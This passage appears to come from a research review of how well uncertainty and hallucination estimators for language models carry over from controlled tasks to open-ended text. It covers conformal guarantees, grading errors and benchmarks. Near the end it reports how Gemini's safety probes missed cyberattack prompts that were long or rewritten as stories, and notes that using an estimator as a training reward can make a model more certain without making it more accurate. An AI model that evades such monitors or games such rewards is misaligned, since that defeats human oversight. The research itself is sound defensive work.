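For every target recall r\* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they found a threshold that reached the target on the graded questions. They then measured r, the recall that the same threshold reached on the test questions. The average recall error (ARE) is the average gap over the set R of all targets:

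ARE = (1/|R|) × Σ |r\* − r|

An ARE of 0.10 means recall missed its target by 10 percentage points on average. The worst value is 0.5, which occurs if the wrong answers in the test data all score above every threshold or all score below every threshold. The measure doesn't show whether recall was too high or too low, and it ignores false alarms. A low ARE also doesn't make an estimator useful. Random scores would have a low ARE, because a threshold that flags 80% of random numbers in one dataset flags about 80% in any other.

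These are results for Llama-3 8B, tested on TriviaQA:

| Estimator | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity (spread of sampled answers) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| MARS (token probabilities, weighted by importance) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
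| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) (the model's judgment of its own answer) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention Score (the model's attention patterns) | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| INSIDE (differences between activations across samples) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

If about a third of the answers were wrong, chance alone would produce errors of around 0.03 with samples of this size, so most of the thresholds set on TriviaQA were about as accurate as they could be. Semantic entropy and P(True) had the same error there, so a test on TriviaQA alone would not have shown that only one of the two thresholds would stay accurate after the change to maths. Results were similar in the reverse direction, where thresholds from TriviaQA gave errors on school maths of 0.068 for semantic entropy, 0.260 for P(True) and 0.275 for INSIDE.

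Semantic entropy, MARS and Eccentricity stayed below 0.09 in every test on both Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. A variant of Eccentricity stayed just below 0.10, and the other 15 estimators exceeded 0.10 at least once.

On GPT-4o-mini, some thresholds worked better when they came from a different dataset. The error for semantic entropy on TriviaQA was 0.060 with a threshold from TriviaQA and 0.045 with one from school maths. This may be chance, since the model makes few mistakes on TriviaQA, which leaves few wrong answers to set the threshold with. But LARS, the trained scorer that uses token probabilities, had an error of 0.289 on TriviaQA with a maths threshold and 0.395 on maths with a TriviaQA threshold.

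### Why some thresholds may have held

Nobody has tested why these thresholds held or failed, but the way each score is computed suggests some explanations.

Answer length is probably one cause, since maths answers include worked steps. Attention Score adds up a term for every token, so it changes with length whether or not the answer is right. This would explain why its threshold carried over perfectly between the two trivia sets but failed between maths and trivia. A plain average of token log-probabilities corrects for length but gives the routine words in a worked solution as much weight as the rest. MARS gives those words less weight, which may be why its threshold was more stable.

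INSIDE compares activations at the last token of each sampled answer. Those activations probably reflect the kind of text as well as how much the samples agree. Semantic entropy and Eccentricity depend more on whether the samples mean the same thing, which should be comparable across subjects. But this explanation is incomplete, because four other estimators that compare the meanings of samples had errors between 0.141 and 0.191 with thresholds set on maths questions. A user therefore can't tell from an estimator's type whether its threshold will work on another kind of question.

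Training SAPLMA and LARS on data that included both trivia and school maths did not solve the problem either. Even perfect calibration would not be enough. Suppose wrong trivia answers typically get 60% confidence and wrong maths answers 20%. The scores can still be calibrated if 40% of trivia answers at 60% confidence and 80% of maths answers at 20% confidence are wrong. But an alarm that flags answers below 30% confidence would catch the typical maths error and miss the typical trivia error.

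The purpose of the threshold also matters. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds to maximise F1, which depends on the base rate of errors. On common-sense questions, where 2.5% of answers were wrong, thresholds tuned on subjects with many errors had an F1 of only 0.06. Flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05.

In a separate test of ranking, Bakman and colleagues found that typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on most estimators. A prompt urging the model to answer confidently worsened ranking more, especially for methods based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare sampled answers were less affected.

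### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer has 99 graded multiple-choice questions and wants a system that returns a short list of options containing the right answer at least 90% of the time:

1. For each graded question, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the right option.
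2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and keep the options at or below the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other scores. In 90 of those positions, it is at or below the threshold, so the list has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. With n graded questions and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

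This argument does not depend on how good the model or the score is. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer and may include every option.

The argument assumes that the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds when all of them are drawn at random from one pool, but not when the graded questions come from a trivia benchmark and the new one comes from users' requests for biographies.

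### A guarantee for factual claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) extended the method to free text. The system removes doubtful claims from a reply until the rest are all correct with a chosen probability. GPT-4 writes the reply, splits it into claims and merges the remaining claims into a new text. Each claim's score is the number of times it appears in five other replies to the same question.

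For each graded reply, they find the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. Suppose a reply has claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim with a score of 3 is false. The cutoff has to be above 3, which also removes the claim with a score of 1, even if it is true. The threshold for new replies is the cutoff high enough to remove every false claim from the required share of graded replies, with the same small correction as in the multiple-choice case.

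Mohri and Hashimoto tested the system on biographies, search-engine questions and competition maths. They graded 50 replies from each dataset themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Of the original biographies, 25% to 30% contained no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On each of the other two datasets, filtering raised the share of fully correct replies by about 15 percentage points. It removed about a quarter of the claims from the search-engine answers and a tenth from the maths solutions.

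They also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average share of correct replies closely matched the target, but the share varied across splits with a standard deviation of about nine points. Some of this variation is measurement noise, since each test half had only 25 replies. But a user sets one threshold from one graded sample, and the guarantee covers only the average over such samples.

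Mohri and Hashimoto's result is good evidence that a threshold can work on open-ended text if it is set using graded examples of the same kind of text. It doesn't show that a threshold set on trivia would work on biographies, because they set a separate threshold for each dataset.

### When the questions or the model change

Even when the mix of questions stays the same, the guarantee can fail for particular kinds of question, because it covers only the average over all of them. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set one threshold for Mistral 7B's replies about inventions and landmarks. It met the overall target but was stricter than necessary for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. If users later asked mainly about landmarks, the overall error rate would rise above the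 target.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of change in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. They set thresholds for a chosen recall using Llama-3 8B's wrong answers to equal numbers of trivia and school maths questions, then applied those thresholds to 100 different mixes of the two kinds. Recall was close to the target on average but varied widely from mix to mix. An alarm set this way could pass a test on one mix and then miss far more errors than expected when users ask a different mix of questions.

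A complete change of subject can also break the guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds on one subject of a multiple-choice exam and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The resulting lists of options were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each of the 16 models, the lists fell well short of this on some pairs, and for several models they fell short on more than half. The format and the number of options stayed the same, so this was a much smaller change than moving from an exam to free text.

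The guarantee can fail even with the same questions and the same model. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the model's numerical precision. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable options, and companies often lower the precision to save memory. The table shows averages over eight small models on the MMLU-Pro exam, all run at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

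| Settings used to choose the threshold | Promised error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in use | 10% | 9.8% |
| Different, average of 11 combinations | 10% | 36.1% |
| Different, worst combination | 10% | 49.2% |

For example, suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the second option is right. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25 keeps the right answer at the higher temperature but drops it at the lower one, even though the options are ranked the same.

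The failures occurred mostly at low temperatures. On other combinations of model and dataset, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or made the lists longer than necessary, so a developer can't correct for a change of settings with a fixed adjustment.

The closest test on free text is Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). They used Mohri and Hashimoto's graded GPT-4 claims to set thresholds for filtering text written by smaller open models. The share of fully correct replies could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the largest shortfall was on maths. Thresholds set using 50 replies from the model being filtered avoided this problem. The GPT-4 sample was the same size, so sample size can't explain the difference.

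Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the true claims in each test reply with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct replies dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the graded replies brought the share back to the target, but only by making the threshold so strict that far more replies ended up empty. An empty reply counts as fully correct, so the guarantee held while the system became much less useful. The test was harsh because the researchers kept only false claims that a language model judged it might have produced itself.

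### Adapting the threshold

Several of these groups also proposed repairs, which require different kinds of data:

| Repair | Data it requires |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to graded questions that resemble the new one (Wang and colleagues) | Graded examples of every kind of question |
| Give more weight to graded questions that are typical of the new setting (Lin and colleagues) | Graded questions from the old setting and ungraded ones from the new setting |
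| Predict a suitable threshold from the prompt (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | Several hundred graded replies per category |
| Use the strictest of several thresholds (Doula and Mühlhäuser) | Graded examples for every combination of settings |

If legal questions make up 10% of the graded sample but 40% of the questions in use, each graded legal question should get a weight of 4, and every other graded question a weight of 2/3. Free-form prompts don't come with such categories, so Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and derived the weights from its predictions.

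The standard version of this method also gives a weight to the new question. If that question looks very different from the graded ones, its weight dominates and the system keeps every option, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information. Lin and colleagues replaced this weight with the largest weight of any graded question. The typical share of lists containing the right answer rose for every model, and the lists became only modestly longer. But the actual rate can now fall below the guaranteed 90%, by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between settings. Measuring that would require graded answers from the new setting.

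Weighting corrects for changes in which questions people ask. It assumes that, for similar questions, scores relate to correctness the same way in both settings. It also needs some overlap between the questions in the two settings, so it can't make a sample of short trivia questions resemble requests for biographies. Lin and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and note that open-ended text would require new scores and new ways to evaluate them.

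An operator may also need the system to answer a minimum share of questions, since a system can achieve a low error rate by answering almost none. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that either guarantees both the error rate and the share answered or gives no guarantee. It uses graded questions from the old setting and ungraded ones from the new setting. In 1,024 simulated cases, it gave a guarantee in 583 when given the exact difference between the settings, but in only 8 when it had to estimate that difference. None of these guarantees failed. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction clearly missed the requirements in 40 cases, though it doesn't guarantee both the error rate and the share answered.

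Liu and colleagues also tried a real change of domain, from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, and their method gave no guarantee. That was probably the right result, because a later analysis estimated that the system could not have met both requirements. But the operator still has no usable threshold, even though both datasets consist of short questions about a given text.

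Another approach is to check whether each new question resembles the graded ones. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, as well as regularly updating the graded sample. *SConU* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty for this check. It computes

p = (1 + number of graded questions at least as uncertain as the new one) / (N + 1)

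where N is the number of graded questions. If only two of 99 graded questions are at least as uncertain, p is 0.03, and the new question is probably too unusual for the guarantee to apply. This check can catch unfamiliar questions that make the model hesitate. Like other methods based on the model's own uncertainty, it would miss confident errors.

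## Long tasks with exact answers, and grading errors in free text

Every measure of an estimator depends on accurate grades. Researchers usually grade free text with a formula that counts words shared with a reference answer, or with another language model, and both mislabel some answers. If the grader tends to mark correct answers wrong when the estimator rates them as uncertain, the estimator will look better than it is.

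Some researchers have measured how much grading errors change published results. Others avoid these errors by setting long tasks whose full answer a program can compute.

### Grading by word overlap

ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Precision P is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is

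F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers count an answer as right if its score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has six words, one of which matches the reference, so P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer fails, and so does any other correct answer of six or more words when the reference is one word. But if the reference is "Charles I", the wrong answer "Charles II" scores 0.5 and passes.

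An estimator could only count words and treat longer answers as more uncertain. The table shows eight invented answers to questions with one-word references, and the scores of a second estimator that ranks the answers perfectly.

| Words in the answer | Correct? | Word-overlap score | Grade | Score of the perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | right | 0.10 |
| 2 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.60 |
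| 3 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.90 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | right | 0.40 |
| 7 | yes | 0.25 | wrong | 0.20 |
| 8 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.70 |
| 9 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.80 |
| 10 | yes | 0.18 | wrong | 0.30 |

Among the 16 possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, the wrong answer is longer in eight, so the word count has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. But the grader marks both long correct answers wrong. Its labels give 12 pairs, and the answer labeled wrong is longer in 10 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The perfect estimator has a true AUROC of 1 but also gets 0.83 with these labels, so a researcher who trusted them could not tell the two estimators apart.

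Real estimators can behave like the word count, since the probability of a whole reply falls as the reply gets longer.

### Random errors and shared errors

Not every grading error distorts a comparison in this way. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens when the errors have nothing to do with the estimator's scores. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

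measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71, and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.64. Both measured values are closer to 0.5 than the true ones, but the better estimator still scores higher.

The ranking of estimators can change when the grader's errors and the estimator's scores have a common cause. If the grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer when the estimator assigns it high confidence, the measured AUROC is too high, and in the opposite case it is too low. Length is one such cause, and Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be another, because they may make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

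Santilli and colleagues tested eight estimators with seven graders, on four sets of questions and four small models. They asked the models to answer in one short, complete sentence. Word overlap gives such answers low scores when the reference is only a word or two. Four people each graded 450 of the answers, and the graders that used a language model agreed with them best. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty estimate, was competitive with real estimators when the answers were graded by word overlap, but it ranked last with the language-model graders.

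### The same detectors with a different grader

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, graded the same answers by word overlap and again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA, and two small models. The table gives average AUROCs. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token. EigenScore is the score INSIDE computes, and eRank is another measure based on activations.

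| Estimator | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

On Llama, eRank came first of six estimators when answers were graded by word overlap and fourth when they were graded by the model judge, while semantic entropy rose from third to first. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, but the correct figure is 31%, because the difference should be divided by the starting value, not the lower one.

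Length probably explains much of the change for eRank and EigenScore, whose scores correlated with answer length at 0.76 to 0.89. It can't explain everything, since perplexity correlated with length at 0.84 on Llama and still did slightly better with the model judge. In a separate test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC on Natural Questions with word-overlap grading rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

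The model judge made mistakes too. People checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include cases where the two graders disagreed. They agreed with 74% of the model judge's "wrong" grades, but with only 40% of those from word overlap. Both graders would probably do better on a random sample, but the model judge's grades are still not a reliable substitute for known correct answers.

Length remained a good predictor even with the model judge. When Janiak and colleagues put five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, behind only semantic entropy at 0.732. This seems to contradict the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where length came last. The prompts may account for the difference. If a model has seen examples of very short answers, a long reply is unusual and may be a sign that the answer is wrong, whereas a model asked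 to answer in a sentence gives replies of similar length. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer.

So length can be a real sign of error on a quiz, and better grading will not remove that correlation. If an estimator relies on length, its score on the quiz would be valid, but it could still fail on biographies, where a long reply may just mean that the person had an eventful life.

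### Choosing a grader that favours a method

A researcher can make a method look better by choosing the grader that gives it the best result. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three on question-answering tests. They compared the average over several language-model judges with the result from whichever grader suited the method best.

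| Method | In the top three, average of several judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |

Anyone who picks one grader from the many in use makes the same choice, usually without intending to or seeing its effect. Using a language model as the judge still leaves some freedom, because a different prompt or model gives different labels. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved that standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges helped little. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

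Ielanskyi and colleagues also used tasks that a program can check, including one in which the model writes a text that meets stated constraints. This task is closer to open-ended writing than a quiz is, because two valid texts may share nothing except that they meet the constraints. Graders that compare a text with a reference did poorly on it. Only the largest judge models, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the estimators that correlated with the ranking from exact checking. A judge that works on trivia may therefore need separate validation for questions with many good answers.

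### Apparent transfer and apparent failure

Grading errors make it harder to compare results on quizzes and long text. Suppose a researcher grades a quiz by word overlap and a set of biographies with a language model. Perplexity's score as an uncertainty estimator could be 0.85 on the quiz and 0.58 on the biographies even if perplexity worked equally well on both, because changing the grader alone caused a drop of that size with Mistral.

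Random grading errors can also make a probe look as if it fails to transfer. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.85 on both trivia and biographies, and half of the claims in the biographies are false. If the checker mislabels 16% of the claims at random, the measured AUROC on biographies is 0.74. That error rate is realistic, since a person disagreed with Claude on 16% of the entities in the check by Obeso and colleagues. About 28% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower the measured AUROC to 0.65, the value Kang and colleagues reported for the SAPLMA probe on biographies.

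Random errors might therefore explain why all 15 biography scores in that comparison fell between 0.636 and 0.698. They do less to explain why stated confidence rose from ninth place on trivia to first on biographies, because they leave the expected order unchanged. Either stated confidence is better suited to biographies, or the labels were biased towards it. Labels from a language model could have this bias if the judge makes the same factual mistakes as the model it grades, since it would then mark as correct the errors that the model states with most confidence. Santilli and colleagues warn of this risk when one model serves as both the judge and part of the estimator. In the long-text tests by Bakman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote one of the two sets of claims and also judged the search results for them.

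An estimator can also appear to transfer only because both tests share a grading error. For example, if graders mark long answers wrong too often on both the quiz and the open-ended test, an estimator that tracks length will seem to work on both.

The texts in a benchmark can also reveal the answer, even when the labels are good. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six collections of text. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the model's internals, got nearly perfect scores by exploiting how researchers had built some widely used collections. After controlling for this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and their own new probe.

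### Long outputs that a program can check

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided using a grader. Each task in their benchmark, SALT, has a long answer with exactly one correct form. A program generates each problem along with its solution.

| Task | What the model writes | Average items per answer |
|---|---|---|
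| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G | 97 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 29 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from given formulas | 21 |
| Word collection | All words of one category in a passage, such as animals, in order | 20 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 13 |
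| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 3 |

The tasks contain 54,797 items in total. An item is the smallest part of an answer that has meaning by itself, such as one entry of a matrix. A line is a larger group of items, such as a row. A program compares each item with the item in the same position in the solution. The matrix products are not very long, but each task counts equally in the averages.

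Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared eight ways of combining token probabilities into a score, and also had the models judge their own answers. They tested no probes and no methods that compare sampled answers, so SALT does not yet provide evidence about semantic entropy.

### Finding the wrong item in an answer

Within a single answer, the scores were poor at separating right items from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Amit and colleagues also pooled items and lines across all answers and compared the two. The scores ranked lines clearly better than items, so a model's token probabilities may indicate that one row of a matrix is more likely than another to contain an error without indicating which number in it is wrong.

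Pooling items from different answers can make an estimator look much better than it is within one answer. Suppose a model gets nine of ten items right on an easy problem, with 95% confidence in each, and one of ten right on a hard problem, with 60% confidence in each. The scores within each answer are all the same, so the AUROC for each answer is 0.5. When the 20 items are pooled, the AUROC is 0.90, because most right items come from the easy problem and most wrong ones from the hard problem.

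The same thing can happen with biographies. If a model knows one person well and another badly, a score can separate claims about the two just by reflecting how well known each person is. An AUROC that pools claims from many passages may therefore overstate how well an estimator picks out the four false claims in one biography.

Even tasks with exact solutions require some grading decisions. If a model translates a DNA sequence perfectly except that it drops one letter near the start, every later letter is one place too early and most of them count as wrong, though the model may have had good reason to be confident in them. When Amit and colleagues allowed for skipped or added items, measured accuracy rose, most noticeably on the logic task. They kept the strict rule of matching by position because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake. They also list position as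 one possible reason why items were harder to rank than lines, so the scoring rule may explain some of the weakness at the item level.

### Errors that build up in long answers

On SALT, the average token probability of an item also became less well calibrated as the answer got longer, with a calibration error of roughly 0.2 near the start and more than 0.5 near the end. Calibration tests on short answers can't detect this change because they resemble only the start of a long answer.

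Earlier mistakes partly explain why later items are less accurate. Amit and colleagues edited the beginnings of DNA answers and had the models write the next item again. Replacing right items with wrong ones lowered the chance of a right next item by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong items raised it by 12 points. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so the models did worse because their answer so far contained errors, not because the next step had become harder.

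Length had a separate effect, most of which appeared within about the first 67 items. But Amit and colleagues did not vary length independently, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with edited answers.

### Reasoning makes answers better and ranking worse

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether prompting or training made them reason before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but lowered the AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to 0.58.

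The typical loss was probably smaller than the headline figure. An appendix to the same paper gives median falls in AUROC of about 2% for prompting a model to reason, 5% for models trained to reason and 11.6% for both together. The direction of the effect is consistent across these figures, but its size is uncertain.

One likely reason for the loss is that SALT scores only the final answer. By then the model has already settled each item in its reasoning, and it mostly copies the results. Copying is easy, so the token probabilities are high whether the reasoning was right or wrong. If this is the explanation, an estimator that also examined the reasoning, or compared several separate attempts, might avoid much of the loss.

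Amit and colleagues found that higher accuracy explained all of the improvement in calibration, with no significant effect of reasoning beyond that. A model that is always confident becomes better calibrated just by being right more often, so the improvement did not mean that the models had become better judges of their own answers.

### Whether the best estimator stays best

Developers who choose an estimator on a controlled task need the estimators to rank in the same order on other tasks. Amit and colleagues directly tested whether they do, and whether the ranking of models also holds. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

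| What they ranked | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by accuracy | GPQA Diamond | 0.85 |
| Models, by accuracy | MMLU-Pro | 0.84 |
| Models, by accuracy | LLM-Arena (users' preferences) | 0.73 |
| Confidence measures, by calibration error on lines | AIME | 0.74 |
| Confidence measures, by AUROC on lines | AIME | 0.68 |
| Confidence measures | MMLU-Pro | Weak |

AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. SALT and MMLU-Pro ranked models similarly by accuracy but differed on which uncertainty estimator worked best. A benchmark may therefore be a poor basis for choosing an estimator even if it ranks models in a familiar order.

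A correlation of 0.68 also doesn't rule out that a developer who picks the best measure on SALT will get a mediocre one on AIME. If the best of eight measures on SALT came fifth on AIME, and the next four each moved up one place, the rank correlation would still be 0.76. The correlation may also overstate how useful SALT is for choosing measures, because the eight measures are closely related. Two of them, perplexity and its logarithm, always put answers in the same order and so have the same AUROC. Agreement on the ranking of such similar measures doesn't show that a developer could use a benchmark to choose correctly between, for example, a probe and semantic entropy.

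The agreement depended on the method used to convert raw scores into probabilities. It was also weaker for items than for lines, perhaps because AIME grades only whole answers. A developer would have to know in advance which version of the SALT ranking to trust.

AIME has one number per question and MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so these are also easier tests of transfer than a move to open-ended text. If the ranking of confidence measures changes between two controlled tasks, there is little reason to expect it to hold for biographies or advice. Ielanskyi and colleagues found a similar result with a wider range of estimators, with different methods doing best on question answering, code and constrained text.

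### 685,000 answers to science questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, also combined long outputs with exact grading, but they graded only the final answer, which a program could check. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 open models to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses to most prompts. The models reasoned at length, sometimes for hundreds of words, before giving a number or, for multiple-choice questions, judging whether one option was correct.

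The study covered four estimators that give a score between 0 and 1:

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer frequency (the share of sampled responses that reach the same answer) | Best calibrated |
| Stated confidence | Mostly a few high percentages, with little relation to accuracy in models not trained to reason |
| P(True) (the model's judgment of its own answer) | Often close to 1, with no useful relation to accuracy |
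| Claim-conditioned probability (how much probability goes to words that keep the meaning) | Close to 0 for long responses |

When Müller and colleagues used claim-conditioned probability to score whole solutions to controlled questions, it failed because it multiplies one value per token and so shrinks with length, just as the probability of a whole reply does. Most failures in the literature are of methods that were validated on controlled tasks and then failed on free text, but this method was made for claims in free text and had earlier been tested on biographies and other encyclopaedic text.

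Answer frequency did well, but conditions were favourable because a program can easily tell whether two responses end in the same number or verdict. Müller and colleagues say that matching answers by meaning is an obstacle in open-ended text, and that their structured formats limit how far the findings apply there.

They also show with real data that calibration error alone can mislead. In one of their examples, the scores have no meaningful relation to accuracy, yet the calibration error is lower than in another example. The improvement in calibration that Amit and colleagues traced to higher accuracy is open to the same objection.

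The effect of reasoning varied between model families. In a separate multiple-choice test, ordinary chat training pushed nearly all of a model's probability onto one option. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one option, but the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread theirs more and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods caused the difference, so a result for one reasoning model may not hold for another.

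On SALT, scores based on token probabilities beat the models' own judgments in both ranking and calibration, and on the science questions those judgments were mostly useless. A developer who saw only these two studies would reject stated confidence, although it came first on biographies. Having people check a sample of the biography labels, without seeing the models' confidence, would help show whether stated confidence really suits biographies better or the labels were biased in its favour.

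## When validation on controlled tasks is enough for use in oversight

A hospital whose chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day could use an uncertainty estimator in several ways, which depend on different properties of the estimator. Staff could check the most doubtful answers first. The software could block doubtful answers or pass them to a person. The developer could train the chatbot to get better scores from the estimator. The hospital could cite tests of the estimator as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

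| Use | What the estimator needs | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting outputs for human review | Good ranking | Reviewers read the wrong outputs |
| Blocking or escalating automatically | Known recall and false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold | Errors get through, or users lose good answers |
| Serving as a training reward | Scores that stay accurate while training pushes them up | The model becomes more certain but not more accurate |
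| Supporting a safety claim | A lower limit on recall in the setting that the claim covers | People rely on an unsafe system |

### What deployed systems have tested

Software for attaching estimators to live systems is easy to find. *UQLM* (2025) presents a Python package of estimators for use on a running model, when users rarely have a correct answer to compare with. A session on the package at PyData Global (2025) covered how to choose a threshold and then block the reply, warn the user or send the case to a person. *Undercurrent* (2026) runs probes inside the software that serves a model to many users at once, and a probe can stop a reply partway through. It includes no trained probes, so users have to supply and validate their own. The monitoring company Datadog built a hallucination detector for applications that answer from retrieved documents, focused on using a language model as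 the judge.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind validated probes before deploying them. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect malicious prompts rather than wrong answers, but the same problem of transfer arises. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts.

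| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt, which a test on short prompts would not have revealed. It averages its score over all tokens, so a few malicious lines in a huge prompt barely change the result. The selected probe instead uses the highest score of any ten-token window. Another design that relies on the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

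Kramár and colleagues also used the probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini judged about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Rare errors and false alarms

In the example near the start, an estimator with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate was right in 89% of its flags when half the answers were wrong, but in only 14% when 2% were. The general formula, for recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, is:

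share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Controlled tasks often have a high base rate of errors, because researchers choose questions hard enough to produce them or deliberately balance true and false statements.

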